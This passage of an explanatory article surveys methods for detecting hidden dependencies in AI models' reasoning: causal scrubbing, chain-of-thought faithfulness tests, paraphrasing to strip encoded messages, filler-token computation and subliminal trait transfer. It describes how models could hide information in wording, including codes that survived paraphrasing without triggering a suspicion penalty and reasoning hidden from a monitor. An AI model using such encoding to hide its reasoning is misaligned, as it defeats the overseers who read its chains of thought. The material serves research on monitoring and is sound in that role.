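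The refund model could produce a correlation between numbered lists and refunds in the same way. If it decides whether to give a refund while it writes the summary, the decision might affect the list format even though nothing later depends on the format. Finding this correlation would be a good reason to run a perturbation test, but it wouldn't show a hidden dependency.

Correlation can also fail to detect that a receiver is using the messages. Suppose the sender always announces its action truthfully and the receiver always picks the best reply. With random payoffs, the best reply to a given announcement is the first action in some games and the second in others. Averaged over many games, the message and the receiver's action are uncorrelated, even though the receiver uses every message.

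Lowe and colleagues warn against setting the messages to zero after training, because this gives the agents inputs unlike those they were trained on. To compare training methods, they recommend training agents with and without a message channel from the start. But according to *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), the channel also adds capacity to the network, which may help the agents learn even if they never communicate. Replacing one ordinary message with another avoids both problems.

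### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies this kind of swap inside a network to test explanations of how the network produces its answers. An explanation lists the internal parts that matter and what each one represents, and this determines which swaps should be harmless. If a part doesn't matter, its value from any other input should work just as well. If it matters only because it registers whether a text starts with an opening bracket, then for a text that does, its value from any other such text should work. The method works backwards from the output, makes all the permitted swaps at once, and compares the network's average performance before and after.

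Redwood Research swapped in values from other inputs instead of deleting parts of the network because deletion tests a different claim. A network may depend on a part's values staying in their usual range without depending on the particular value for the current input. Setting the part to zero or to its average removes both the usual range and that particular value. Swapping in a value from another input keeps the usual range and removes only the connection to the current input. Resampling the list formats does the same in the refund desk case.

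Redwood Research first tried the method on a small network that checks whether brackets balance. The explanations it tested recovered between 72% and 88% of the network's performance, with the most detailed explanation scoring lowest. On this scale, 100% is the original network's performance and 0% is the performance measured after shuffling the correct answers. Redwood then tested explanations of induction, in which a language model that has seen B follow A earlier in a text predicts B the next time A appears. The standard explanation recovered only 35%, and a version with more routes for the information recovered 86%.

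It isn't clear how good 86% is. One co-author later wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret these numbers, and that an explanation at that level might be nearly right or might be useless for safety work. In another comment, co-author Buck Shlegeris wrote that the disappointing results had persuaded the team to give up interpretability research. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* later brought formal significance tests to this area, applying them to six published explanations.

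A false explanation can also get a perfect score, because the method compares averages. Suppose the refund reader follows the list format in every case, but the format is right for domestic orders and reversed for foreign ones. There are equal numbers of each, and half of each deserve a refund. Random swaps then have these effects:

| Orders | Correct with original formats | Correct with swapped formats |
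|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 100% | 50% |
| Foreign | 0% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

D is zero, so the hypothesis that the format doesn't matter passes, even though the reader uses only the format. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* calls this cancellation and demonstrates it on artificial networks whose workings are known. It mostly happens when the original network makes many mistakes, because a swap can't improve on a perfect score.

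One remedy is to measure the change in each case before averaging, so that gains and losses can't offset each other. By this measure, half of all decisions in the table change. But this also counts random changes that have no effect on the average, as in Yan and colleagues' test with corrupted pictures. A null test on the unedited version would show how many random changes there are.

Redwood Research described a related problem in which the swaps themselves reduce the error. Suppose two parts of a network add the same random error, either +1 or −1, to an answer. The answer is always off by 2, so the squared error is 4. If the experimenter swaps the two parts independently, their errors cancel half the time, and the average squared error falls to 2. This apparent improvement can hide the damage from leaving something important out of the explanation. Redwood Research suggested letting an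 opponent add the details to the explanation that would change the score most.

The method also can't separate two features that always occur together in the data, such as the list format and the choice of noun in the earlier example. And it can only make swaps that the dataset provides. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a particular first name in three specific positions and a particular surname in three others, which probably has no match anywhere on the web. List formats are easy to exchange between summaries, but a sentence of reasoning about one problem rarely fits into reasoning about another. Researchers who later tested written reasoning therefore had the model generate a new sentence in the same place.

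## First tests on written reasoning, 2023 and 2024

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied perturbation tests to chain-of-thought to find out whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. Reasoning is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reaches its answer. It might be unfaithful if the model settles on an answer before it writes the reasoning, uses the extra tokens for computation that it doesn't write down, or encodes information in its phrasing.

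The researchers tested an assistant with 175 billion parameters from the AI company Anthropic. They gave it eight sets of multiple-choice questions, drew 100 chains of reasoning for each question, and then asked for the most likely answer. The chains averaged four sentences.

### Four edits

Lanham and colleagues tested whether the model's answer was already fixed before its chain of reasoning ended. They cut each chain after every sentence in turn and asked for an answer straight away. They plotted how often this answer matched the one from the full chain, and used the area above the curve as a score. A score of zero means cutting the chain never changes the answer.

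They also inserted mistakes. A separate model rewrote one sentence of the chain to introduce an error, and the assistant continued from there. In one problem, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The altered sentence changed 24% to 20%. The assistant multiplied 30% by 20% and got 6%, which wasn't among the options. It then chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

Cutting the chain and inserting a mistake both change the meaning of the text, so they mainly test whether the model uses its reasoning at all. They also help test for one kind of hidden dependency, in which the chain helps only by giving the model more tokens to compute with. In that case, cutting the chain should change the answer, but a mistake shouldn't, because the chain stays about as long. Mistakes changed answers more than cuts did on every set of questions. Some of that difference is chance,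 since the model rewrites the rest of the chain after a mistake and can reach a different answer anyway.

| Questions in Lanham and colleagues | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain | Score for cuts | Score for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
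| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The filler test checks more directly whether extra computation alone explains the benefit of reasoning. Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with a row of dots, varying its length from zero to that of the longest chain for that question. If extra computation were enough, accuracy should have risen with the number of dots. It didn't rise on any question set, and it fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, perhaps because long rows of dots are unlike the text the model was trained on. In 2026, Baherwani and colleagues found that newer models do gain from filler.

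A paraphrase test checked for encoded reasoning. A second model reworded part of the chain of thought without seeing the question, so that it would not try to improve the answer. If the phrasing held a code that the original model needed, accuracy should have dropped towards its level without a chain of thought. Accuracy stayed close to the original on almost every question set, however much of the chain was reworded.

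This result is most informative for AQuA, where the chain added 15 points. The chain added less than 5 points on the other sets, including less than one on ARC Easy and none on HellaSwag, so even a code responsible for the entire gain would have been hard to detect there.

### The partial-paraphrase curves

Lanham and colleagues reworded the first sentence of a chain of thought, then the first two, and so on, and let the model write the rest each time. They could then plot how often the final answer matched the original against the share of the chain they had reworded. They didn't reword whole chains, because the last sentences usually state the answer and the model would have copied it.

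In a six-sentence chain with no code in it, fixing only the first sentence leaves the model five to write, so it may well reach a different answer. Fixing five leaves little to vary, even though the wording has changed. The curve should therefore rise steadily from the rate at which two separately drawn chains agree.

Now suppose the model has been encoding intermediate results in its choice of words. Rewording the first three sentences destroys that encoding, and the model has to work out the results again. Keeping the content of those sentences brings it no closer to the original answer, so the curve should stay flat, or fall if the broken encoding misleads the model.

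Scores rose smoothly on most sets of questions. AQuA and LogiQA were slight exceptions, where the rise was slower early in six-sentence chains. Rewording hardly affected the scores, so Lanham and colleagues concluded that any code hidden in the wording could not have contributed much to accuracy.

A rising curve rules out only a code that accounts for most of the agreement. If the content accounted for most of it and a code for the rest, the curve would still rise, but less steeply. A second curve would help, made by leaving the same opening sentences in their original wording and again having the model write the rest. The question also stays in the model's context while it finishes the chain, so the model could restore a lost code before answering.

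### Three bits per kilobyte

A paraphrase test misses any code that survives rewording, and Roger and Greenblatt measured how much of several known codes survived. In most of their experiments, they had GPT-4 answer a question while hiding a random string of bits in its answer, had GPT-3.5-Turbo reword the answer, and then tried to recover the string with a decoder. They used about 250 general instructions and about 250 algebra problems.

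Some of the codes were simple, such as opening with one of 16 sentences or mentioning an age between 0 and 63. In others, GPT-4 encoded the message in an invented acronym or devised its own scheme for each question. Two more came from watermarking, which slightly shifts the probabilities of a model's words.

Roger and Greenblatt measured capacity, the average number of bits that reach the decoder. If a message has n bits and the decoder recovers it perfectly in a fraction f of answers, they estimate the capacity as

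$$C = n - H(f) - (1-f)\log_2(2^n-1)$$

Here $H(f) = -f\log_2 f - (1-f)\log_2(1-f)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a given message got through. For long messages, C is close to fn. If the decoder recovers a 30-bit message from one answer in 20, C is about 1.2 bits per answer. This average can be misleading, because one answer in 20 carries the whole message and the others carry nothing. The formula also treats a partly recovered message as lost, so it tends to underestimate the capacity.

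Several codes carried multiple bits per answer before rewording, but almost all carried less than 2 bits afterwards. The answers averaged roughly 750 to 1,300 bytes, depending on the model and the dataset, so 2 bits per answer is at most 3 bits per kilobyte of text.

A kilobyte is about 1,000 characters, or 170 words of English. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, so 3 bits can pick out one of eight possibilities. Three bits per kilobyte is a tiny share of the possible variation in a model's wording, which was over 600 bits per kilobyte in the answers of one small model, Llama 2 7B, by Roger and Greenblatt's figures.

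A chain of 4 kilobytes, or about 700 words, could still carry

$$4 \times 3 = 12 \text{ bits}, \qquad 2^{12} = 4096 \text{ possibilities}$$

Twelve bits could record twelve yes-or-no decisions or one number from 0 to 4,095. That is too few to spell out a calculation, since a single character of plain text takes 8 bits, but many useful secrets would fit. The refund desk example takes only one bit, and the election year in Roger and Greenblatt's earlier demonstration, with 18 possible values, takes about 4.2. The limit also grows with the length of the chain, so at the same rate 100 kilobytes could carry 300 bits.

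The figure depends on favourable conditions. The paraphraser worked best when it was also given the question and told to keep only what was relevant to that question. It had to be strong enough to rewrite the answer well but too weak to read the code and preserve it. Rewording hardly reduced the quality of the algebra answers, but it reduced the score on general instructions by 8%.

Roger and Greenblatt also needed to penalise suspicious-looking answers, but this didn't always work. Asked for a password, one model gave the hidden message itself, "6JUSHQ". The paraphraser copied it, presumably treating the exact characters as part of the answer. When the encoder checked its own answers for suspicious features, the acronym code still carried an average of 2 bits through paraphrasing without incurring the penalty.

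Roger and Greenblatt designed these codes by hand, and they acknowledge that a model trained for long enough might find better ones. Rewording may also fail to remove a code that lies in the choice of an example or the order of two steps in a program.

Their measurements support Lanham and colleagues' result, but only indirectly, because the two studies used different paraphrasers. Four sentences usually take up less than half a kilobyte. At 3 bits per kilobyte, they could carry one or two bits, which is less than the 2.3 bits needed to pick one of AQuA's five options.

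### Does the measure just track accuracy?

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. To save computation, they measured only how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. A high rate suggests the model doesn't rely on its reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion, so they concluded that larger models tend to produce less faithful reasoning.

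Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated this comparison on three families of open models. They found a similar pattern in two, but the turning point came at about 1 billion parameters in one and somewhere below 7 billion in the other. They also noticed that weak models often choose the same letter whatever the question. Such a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, but this has nothing to do with its reasoning.

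To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options, measured how often the model picked the same letter as before, and divided the original measure by that rate. Before the correction, the measure had almost no relation to accuracy across models and question sets, with an R² of 0.025 (an R² of 1 would mean an exact linear relation). After the correction, R² was 0.74. They argued that a measure so closely related to accuracy is a doubtful measure of faithfulness.

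The correction probably creates part of this correlation. It divides a model's score by how often the model repeats its answer letter after the options are shuffled. With four options, a model that consistently picks the correct answer repeats its letter only about a quarter of the time, so the correction multiplies its score by about four. A model that always picks A has its score divided by one, which leaves it unchanged.

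But the criticism holds even without the correction. Lanham and colleagues' model got 96% of ARC Easy right both with and without a chain of reasoning, so the two sets of answers must agree on at least 92% of the questions, however the model uses its reasoning. Across the eight question sets in the table, the scores for cuts also fall almost steadily as accuracy rises.

One reply is that the measure correctly captures reliance. A model that can already answer a question doesn't need its chain, so a reader can't assume that the chain determined the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites later work in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. Bentham and colleagues object to treating low reliance as unfaithfulness. A capable model might store in its parameters the same facts it writes in its chain, and the chain could then be an accurate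 description even though the model didn't need it to answer.

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, found the same problem in single answers. They used about 1,300 chains that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful, and 69% of the unfaithful ones ended in a wrong answer. They scored each measure by how often it ranks a random unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a random faithful one, where guessing scores 0.5. Flagging chains with wrong answers scored about 0.70. A test that deletes one step at a time scored 0.35, worse than guessing.

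One proposed explanation for the deletion test's score below 0.5 is that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again after losing a step, so the test marks its reasoning as unfaithful. The labels may also partly explain the score, since the annotators could probably see which answers were wrong. But the test also scored below 0.5 on a separate set of chains labeled by experiment rather than by annotators.

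This criticism applies less to the paraphrase test, which compares the same model on the same questions and changes only the wording of the reasoning. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't make a model look free of hidden codes. But when a model is already highly accurate without a chain of thought, as on ARC Easy, the test has little to detect.

### Self-consistency and the inner process

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) made a more general objection in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and the process inside the model, but these tests compare only outputs. In their view, the tests therefore measure self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could produce its answers and explanations through separate internal processes and still keep them consistent.

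Other researchers ran Lanham and colleagues' four tests on 11 open models, using 100 examples from each of five tasks, and the tests often gave conflicting results. For the small model Falcon-7B on one task, 1% of reasoning chains counted as faithful under the cutting test, 0% under the filler test, 5% under the mistake test and 99% under the paraphrase test. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, scored 0% on the first three tests and 100% on the paraphrase test.

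GPT-2 gets these scores because it gives the same answer however the text is edited. A model that ignores a chain of thought will always pass a paraphrase test, so a pass is informative only if other edits show that the model uses the chain. In Lanham and colleagues' study, the results on AQuA meet this condition, but those on ARC Easy barely do.

Lanham and colleagues had already conceded part of the objection. They wrote that they had no independent way to find out how the model actually reasons, and they offered each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure rather than as proof of faithfulness. Edits also test more than consistency. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) points out that a model's answer can agree with its intermediate steps even when the model took a shortcut from the question to the answer. Changing those steps and checking whether the answer changes to match can distinguish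 this case from one where the answer depends on the steps.

The objection also matters less for hidden dependencies than for faithfulness, because an experimenter can observe a hidden dependency from the model's behaviour alone. If accuracy falls when only the wording changes, the model was using the wording. But stable accuracy doesn't show that the chain describes the model's real computation.

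Later researchers built test cases with known right verdicts. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave two copies of a model different false beliefs that led to the same answer. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one copy should say no because she is a researcher, and the other because she is a lawyer. A good test should score each copy's own reason above the other copy's. The paraphrase test was the most reliable. It beat chance in five of eight combinations of model and task, but its best result was only 61% correct. The cutting and filler tests ranged from about 80% correct to below 30%, and the researchers suspect that the truncated sentences were off-distribution.

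Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, used tasks where the output reveals which intermediate steps the model must have computed. On 3,066 reasoning chains from ten models, most tests did little better than guessing, and the best scored 0.70, where guessing scores 0.5. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, addressed the problem by erasing the information in a reasoning step from the model's parameters and checking whether the model's prediction changes.

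### What still holds

The AQuA result holds despite both criticisms. The model needed its chain of thought to do well on these problems, and cutting the chain short or inserting mistakes often changed its answers. Replacing the chain with dots didn't improve its accuracy, and rewording the chain lowered accuracy only slightly. The benefit therefore came mostly from the chain's content, although the tests could have missed a small amount of information encoded in its wording. The tests don't support a general faithfulness score, and none of them is enough on its own to decide whether a particular chain is faithful.

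The results for particular models are now dated. Lanham and colleagues tested a 2023 assistant that wrote about four sentences per question. Current reasoning models write far longer chains, and researchers have since run new paraphrase tests on these models. The 3-bit limit likewise applies only to GPT-3.5-Turbo as a paraphraser and to the codes that Roger and Greenblatt tried.

The size trend has held up worst. Parcalabescu and Frank found no clear relation between size and self-consistency in models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study of 12 open models with up to 685 billion parameters, in which the training method predicted faithfulness better than size did.

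## Tokens that help without carrying content, 2024 to 2026

Rows of dots did not improve the answers of the model that Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023, but many later models answer better with such filler than without it. Filler helps these models because of how a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes text. A transformer has a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every token's position uses a step called attention to combine its own result from the layer below with results from earlier positions, then passes a new result up. The answer position therefore gets only as many rounds of computation as there are layers.

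Dots between the question and the answer don't add sequential rounds of computation, but they give the model more positions to compute at in parallel. The model can add two numbers from the question at one dot's position and two others at the next, then use both sums at the answer position one layer later. The results at the dots' positions can differ between questions even though the dots themselves are the same.

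Unlike filler, written reasoning adds rounds of computation, because each token the model writes is fed back into the first layer. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) therefore describes filler as making computation wider and chain-of-thought as making it deeper, and filler is strictly the weaker of the two. Filler should help least when each step needs the result of the previous one. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that, for an input of length n, about $n^k$ blank tokens provide enough width to evaluate any formula with k variables in a particular formal logic.

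### Dots in place of sums

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, looked for a problem where this width would matter. In their 3SUM task, the model gets a list of short digit strings and has to say whether any three of them, added digit by digit, give a sum ending in 0 at every position. For 05, 75, 22 and 13 the answer is yes, because the digits of 75, 22 and 13 add up to 10 in both positions.

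The number of possible triples grows with the cube of the list's length, while a layer of attention compares positions only in pairs. Dots help with this because each dot's position adds up one pair in one layer, so the pair 75 and 22 gives 97. In the next layer, it searches for a third string that brings the total to zero, here 13. The answer position then only has to check whether any dot found a match.

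Pfau and colleagues trained four-layer transformers with 34 million parameters. With lists of six strings, the models learned the task with or without dots before the answer. With lists of twelve, a model that used dots reached 100% accuracy. A model that had to answer immediately reached 66%, close to guessing, although it trained for five times as many steps.

To check whether the dots' positions contained useful results, the researchers froze a trained model except for its last attention layer and retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the dots. On an easier version of the problem, which a model could solve without dots, 2% of the dots were enough.

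In their second task, 2SUM-Transform, the model must count the pairs that add up to zero, but the digits are shifted by an amount given only at the end of the list. The best of five runs scored 78.7% without intermediate tokens, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written reasoning. Filler produced about 90% of the gain that written reasoning did.

The models needed special training to use the dots. On lists of 14 strings, models trained only on sequences with dots stayed at about 71% accuracy, no better than without dots. The successful models also trained on worked solutions that listed the sum of every pair, which a model can calculate in parallel at the dots' positions. When the worked solutions instead resembled human reasoning, with later steps depending on earlier ones, eight of nine runs failed to learn to use the dots. Reasoning in ordinary text is mostly sequential in this way, so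 it wasn't clear that a language model would ever learn the skill on its own.

### Gains without special training

Large models did learn to use filler tokens. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models 907 fairly easy competition problems and made them answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of the problems this way and 51.0% when the numbers from 1 to 300 were inserted between the problem and the answer. Dots and the dummy text "lorem ipsum" worked about as well.

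Opus 4.5's gain came from the filler tokens themselves rather than from the prompt's announcement that they would give the model extra space to process the problem. When Greenblatt tested the two separately, the model scored 50.4% with only the filler and 45.8% with only the announcement. Five GPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, had no significant gain.

Baherwani and colleagues use three criteria for what they call invisible reasoning: accuracy rises with filler, the rise depends on which filler the model gets, and different models do best with different fillers. They take the third as a sign that the benefit comes from how a model represents the tokens internally, since the words mean the same thing for every model.

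The table shows how much accuracy changed when the numbers from 1 to 100 came before the answer. It covers the ten models for which the researchers could write the start of the answer, which prevented written reasoning. Each score comes from 1,000 problems, so changes of two or three points could be chance.

| Model in Baherwani and colleagues | Arithmetic, no filler | Change | Four-digit multiplication, no filler | Change |
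|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | +10.7 | 96.0% | +1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | +11.2 | 71.8% | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | +8.7 | 61.0% | +4.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | −1.8 | 70.6% | +7.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | −0.6 | 92.0% | +3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | −2.9 | 99.3% | −0.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | +0.6 | 77.0% | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% | +0.2 | 31.5% | +4.3 |
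| GLM-5 | 11.9% | +1.5 | 42.2% | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | −1.3 | 69.6% | −0.4 |

Claude Opus 4.6's apparent 30-point gain on arithmetic is unreliable. The researchers couldn't write the start of its answers for it, and in about 90% of its responses with filler, it wrote out its reasoning. They discarded those responses, and the remaining problems were probably easier than average.

They also tried 17 types of filler, including Fibonacci numbers, US states and the word "pause" repeated. Nearly all of them helped Opus 4.5 and none hurt it. For Qwen3-235B, the effect depended on how many solved examples came first. At one of the filler lengths tested, 13 of the 17 types lowered its multiplication score with no examples, but all 17 raised it with ten. The types that lowered the score most without examples were among those that raised it most with ten.

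Filler also helped Opus 4.5 with a second, hidden task. The model had to multiply two numbers but write "N/A" if the product was odd. It followed this rule for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with filler, and its multiplication didn't get worse. The task is very simple, since a product is odd only when both numbers are odd. Filler brought no significant gain on two harder rules.

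### What the filler positions contribute

Baherwani and colleagues caution that added tokens also change the positions of the other tokens and the attention pattern, so they don't credit the whole gain to extra computation. One of their experiments supports this. When they gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems without solved examples, counting raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. Accuracy was still 60.7% when they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, although these positions could then no longer compute anything about the problem.

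An easier control is to move the filler in front of the question, which keeps the prompt the same length. The model can use only earlier text when it processes each token, so it can't work on the question during filler that comes before it. Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised Opus 4.5's multiplication accuracy from 71.8% to 80.7%, while repeating it before the question raised accuracy only to 73.4%. Prompt length therefore explains little of the gain. Moving the filler also changes the distance between question and answer, so this control can't show whether that distance matters.

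*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) provides stronger evidence for hidden computation. On short systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31.1% to 61.0% and Kimi K2's from 18.4% to 36.4%. On sums such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, dots, counting and the alphabet each raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72%. The same numbers or letters in scrambled order helped less.

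Brauer and colleagues then paired questions that added the same number to different facts. While DeepSeek V3 worked on one question, they replaced the stored results at its filler positions with those from the other. The visible text did not change, because both questions had the same dots. The other question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The stored results at the dots must therefore have contained information about the particular question.

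In sums of two facts, each fact was readable at its own group of filler positions. Swapping only the 12 positions where the first fact was readable had 93% of the effect of swapping all the filler positions.

Attention also shifted, as Baherwani and colleagues had warned. In one middle layer of DeepSeek V3, adding filler cut the share of attention that the answer position gave to the question from 15.8% to 3–4%. Between 13% and 18% went to the filler, which in turn drew on the question. The shift seems to be part of how filler helps here, with the filler relaying information to the answer. The blocked positions in Qwen3-235B couldn't have relayed information this way, so filler probably helps for different reasons in different models and tasks.

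### Training on the wrong traces

A reasoning trace can seem full of content and still help mainly in the way filler does. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues in Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested this with mazes in *Beyond Semantics* (2025; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026). They ran A\*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising squares first, and logged every square it considered. A program can check such a log line by line, which isn't possible with reasoning in ordinary English.

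Researchers trained transformers from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One learned to write only the path through the maze. Another learned to write the search log and then the path. A third trained on the same mazes and paths, but with each log taken from a different maze. On new mazes, the first model found a valid path in 10.0% of cases, the second in 79.9% and the third in 83.3%. The third model wrote a log before every path, but none of its logs was valid for the maze it was solving.

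With a more cave-like type of maze, the irrelevant logs did much better than the correct ones, at 89.1% against 56.2%. A repeat with different starting weights gave 86.8% against 64.9%. A model can therefore learn this task well from traces that have nothing to do with the problem. The traces may help because they provide thousands of extra positions, or because learning to predict search logs teaches a model something about mazes in general. Training another model with rows of dots of the same length would help to separate the two explanations.

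The result is weaker for a model that already has general training. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 mazes, and it solved nearly all new mazes of the same type whether it had trained on paths alone, correct logs or irrelevant logs. On mazes with longer corridors, it solved 99.3% after training on correct logs, 78.2% after paths alone and 76.6% after irrelevant logs, so the irrelevant logs did not help.

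The effect of swapped traces also depends on how hard the problem is. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer, Kambhampati and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial word problems with known solutions. Models trained on swapped traces answered 82% of problems correctly within the range of difficulty seen in training. They solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. A model trained on correct traces still scored 98.8% at fifteen operations. Always answering zero would have scored about 15%.

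An invalid trace can still contain useful information. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces with lightly shuffled words, none of the traces it generated passed their checker, but its accuracy was as high as with clean traces, even on problems longer than any in training. Heavier shuffling lowered accuracy sharply. The lightly shuffled text probably still contained most of the useful information.

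### Why swapped training says little about a finished model

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes the maze experiment as replacing a model's correct traces with irrelevant ones without harming its performance. The researchers made this replacement in the training data, although the description sounds like an edit to a finished model. A model trained on correct traces can learn to copy the path from them, but copying doesn't help a model trained only on traces from other mazes, so it learns to find the path another way.

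The experiment thus has the same limit as Hooker and colleagues' remove-and-retrain test, and doesn't show whether the model trained on correct logs was using the logs it wrote. Testing this would require giving the model a log from another maze at test time and letting it write the path. If it took the path from the log, the path would probably run through walls in the maze it was asked to solve.

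One of the maze results suggests that the model was using the logs. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped a growing share of the training logs, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the swapping became complete. They conclude that logs need to be consistent more than they need to be correct. But we would also expect accuracy to fall in the middle if models rely on the log when it is usually right and are misled when it is wrong.

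Editing the reasoning traces of fully trained models can have large effects on their answers. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested three models on questions where they included a particular item in over 99% of their answers. Inserting hints into the reasoning trace lowered that share by 73 to 92 percentage points. The models' answers clearly depend on their traces, at least when the trace contains an instruction.

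### Replacing text with filler of equal length

A paraphrase test can't detect a dependence on extra tokens. A reworded trace has about as many tokens as the original, so the reader keeps its extra positions and D stays near zero, even if the trace is useful only for its length.

Replacing the trace with irrelevant text of equal length separates the effect of the tokens from that of the content, which deletion can't do. Let $S_{\text{orig}}$ be the score with the original trace, $S_{\text{fill}}$ the score with irrelevant text and $S_{\text{none}}$ the score with no trace at all. Then

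$$S_{\text{orig}} - S_{\text{none}} = (S_{\text{orig}} - S_{\text{fill}}) + (S_{\text{fill}} - S_{\text{none}})$$

The first bracket estimates what the content adds, and the second estimates what the extra tokens add. On Lanham and colleagues' algebra problems, the first bracket accounts for the whole 15-point benefit, because dots didn't help. On 2SUM-Transform, the first bracket is 1.5 points and the second is 14.9, although the score without intermediate tokens comes from a separately trained model.

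Baherwani and colleagues show how deletion alone could wrongly suggest a small hidden dependency. They trained Qwen3-235B to solve two problems in one response, and had a monitor penalise any work on the second problem in the reasoning about the first. The model might still have hidden such work there. Deleting the reasoning about the first problem lowered accuracy on the second from 96.5% to 94.4%, but replacing that reasoning with a single random token restored the full score, so accuracy depended on having something in that position, whatever its content.

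*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) applies the same replacement to single steps in 1,733 reasoning traces. Each trace had a step that seemed unnecessary because the model could answer without it. Replacing this step with equally long text from another problem changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, well within chance. Replacing nearby or random steps in the same way did lower accuracy, which shows that the edit could do damage where the text mattered.

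"Equal length" has to mean an equal number of tokens. The word "pause" may be one token while a large Fibonacci number may be several, so Baherwani and colleagues adjusted each filler to each model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

The first bracket also includes any harm from the filler itself. Text from another problem looks natural but may lead the reader to a wrong answer. Dots can't mislead in this way, but they are further off-distribution. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found that adding more than 64 special padding tokens badly hurt every model tested except one, while periods or line breaks could help.

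An experimenter can catch the worst cases by checking whether $S_{\text{fill}}$ is lower than $S_{\text{none}}$. On Greenblatt's arithmetic problems, for example, Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.2% with no filler and 31.8% with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler, although repeating the problem ten times raised its score to 68.3%. Counting would therefore have been a poor replacement for this model's reasoning on that task, because the counting itself would have caused at least 21 points of any drop. On the competition problems, the same model gained seven points from counting to 300, so the experimenter has to repeat the check for each task.

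## Number lists that pass on a model's traits, 2025 and 2026

In distillation, one model (the student) trains to imitate text produced by another (the teacher). Text that looks meaningless can change the student permanently, but filler tokens affect a model only while it works on an answer. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second copy of the model trained on the lists and came to prefer owls too, although nobody could find anything about owls in the numbers. Nothing had rewarded the teacher for hiding a preference or the student for finding one, whereas image translators had hidden photographs in maps because training rewarded them for it.

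### How the experiment works

Using the original code, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment on small open models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. The procedure has five steps:

1. Give a model a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that tells it to love a certain animal and put that love into its answers. This is the teacher.
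2. Ask the teacher 30,000 times to continue a short sequence with up to ten more numbers below 1,000.
3. Discard every answer that isn't a plain list of numbers in the requested format, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Train a fresh copy of the same model on these lists, without the system prompt. This is the student.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare it with a control student that trained on lists from a model with no system prompt.

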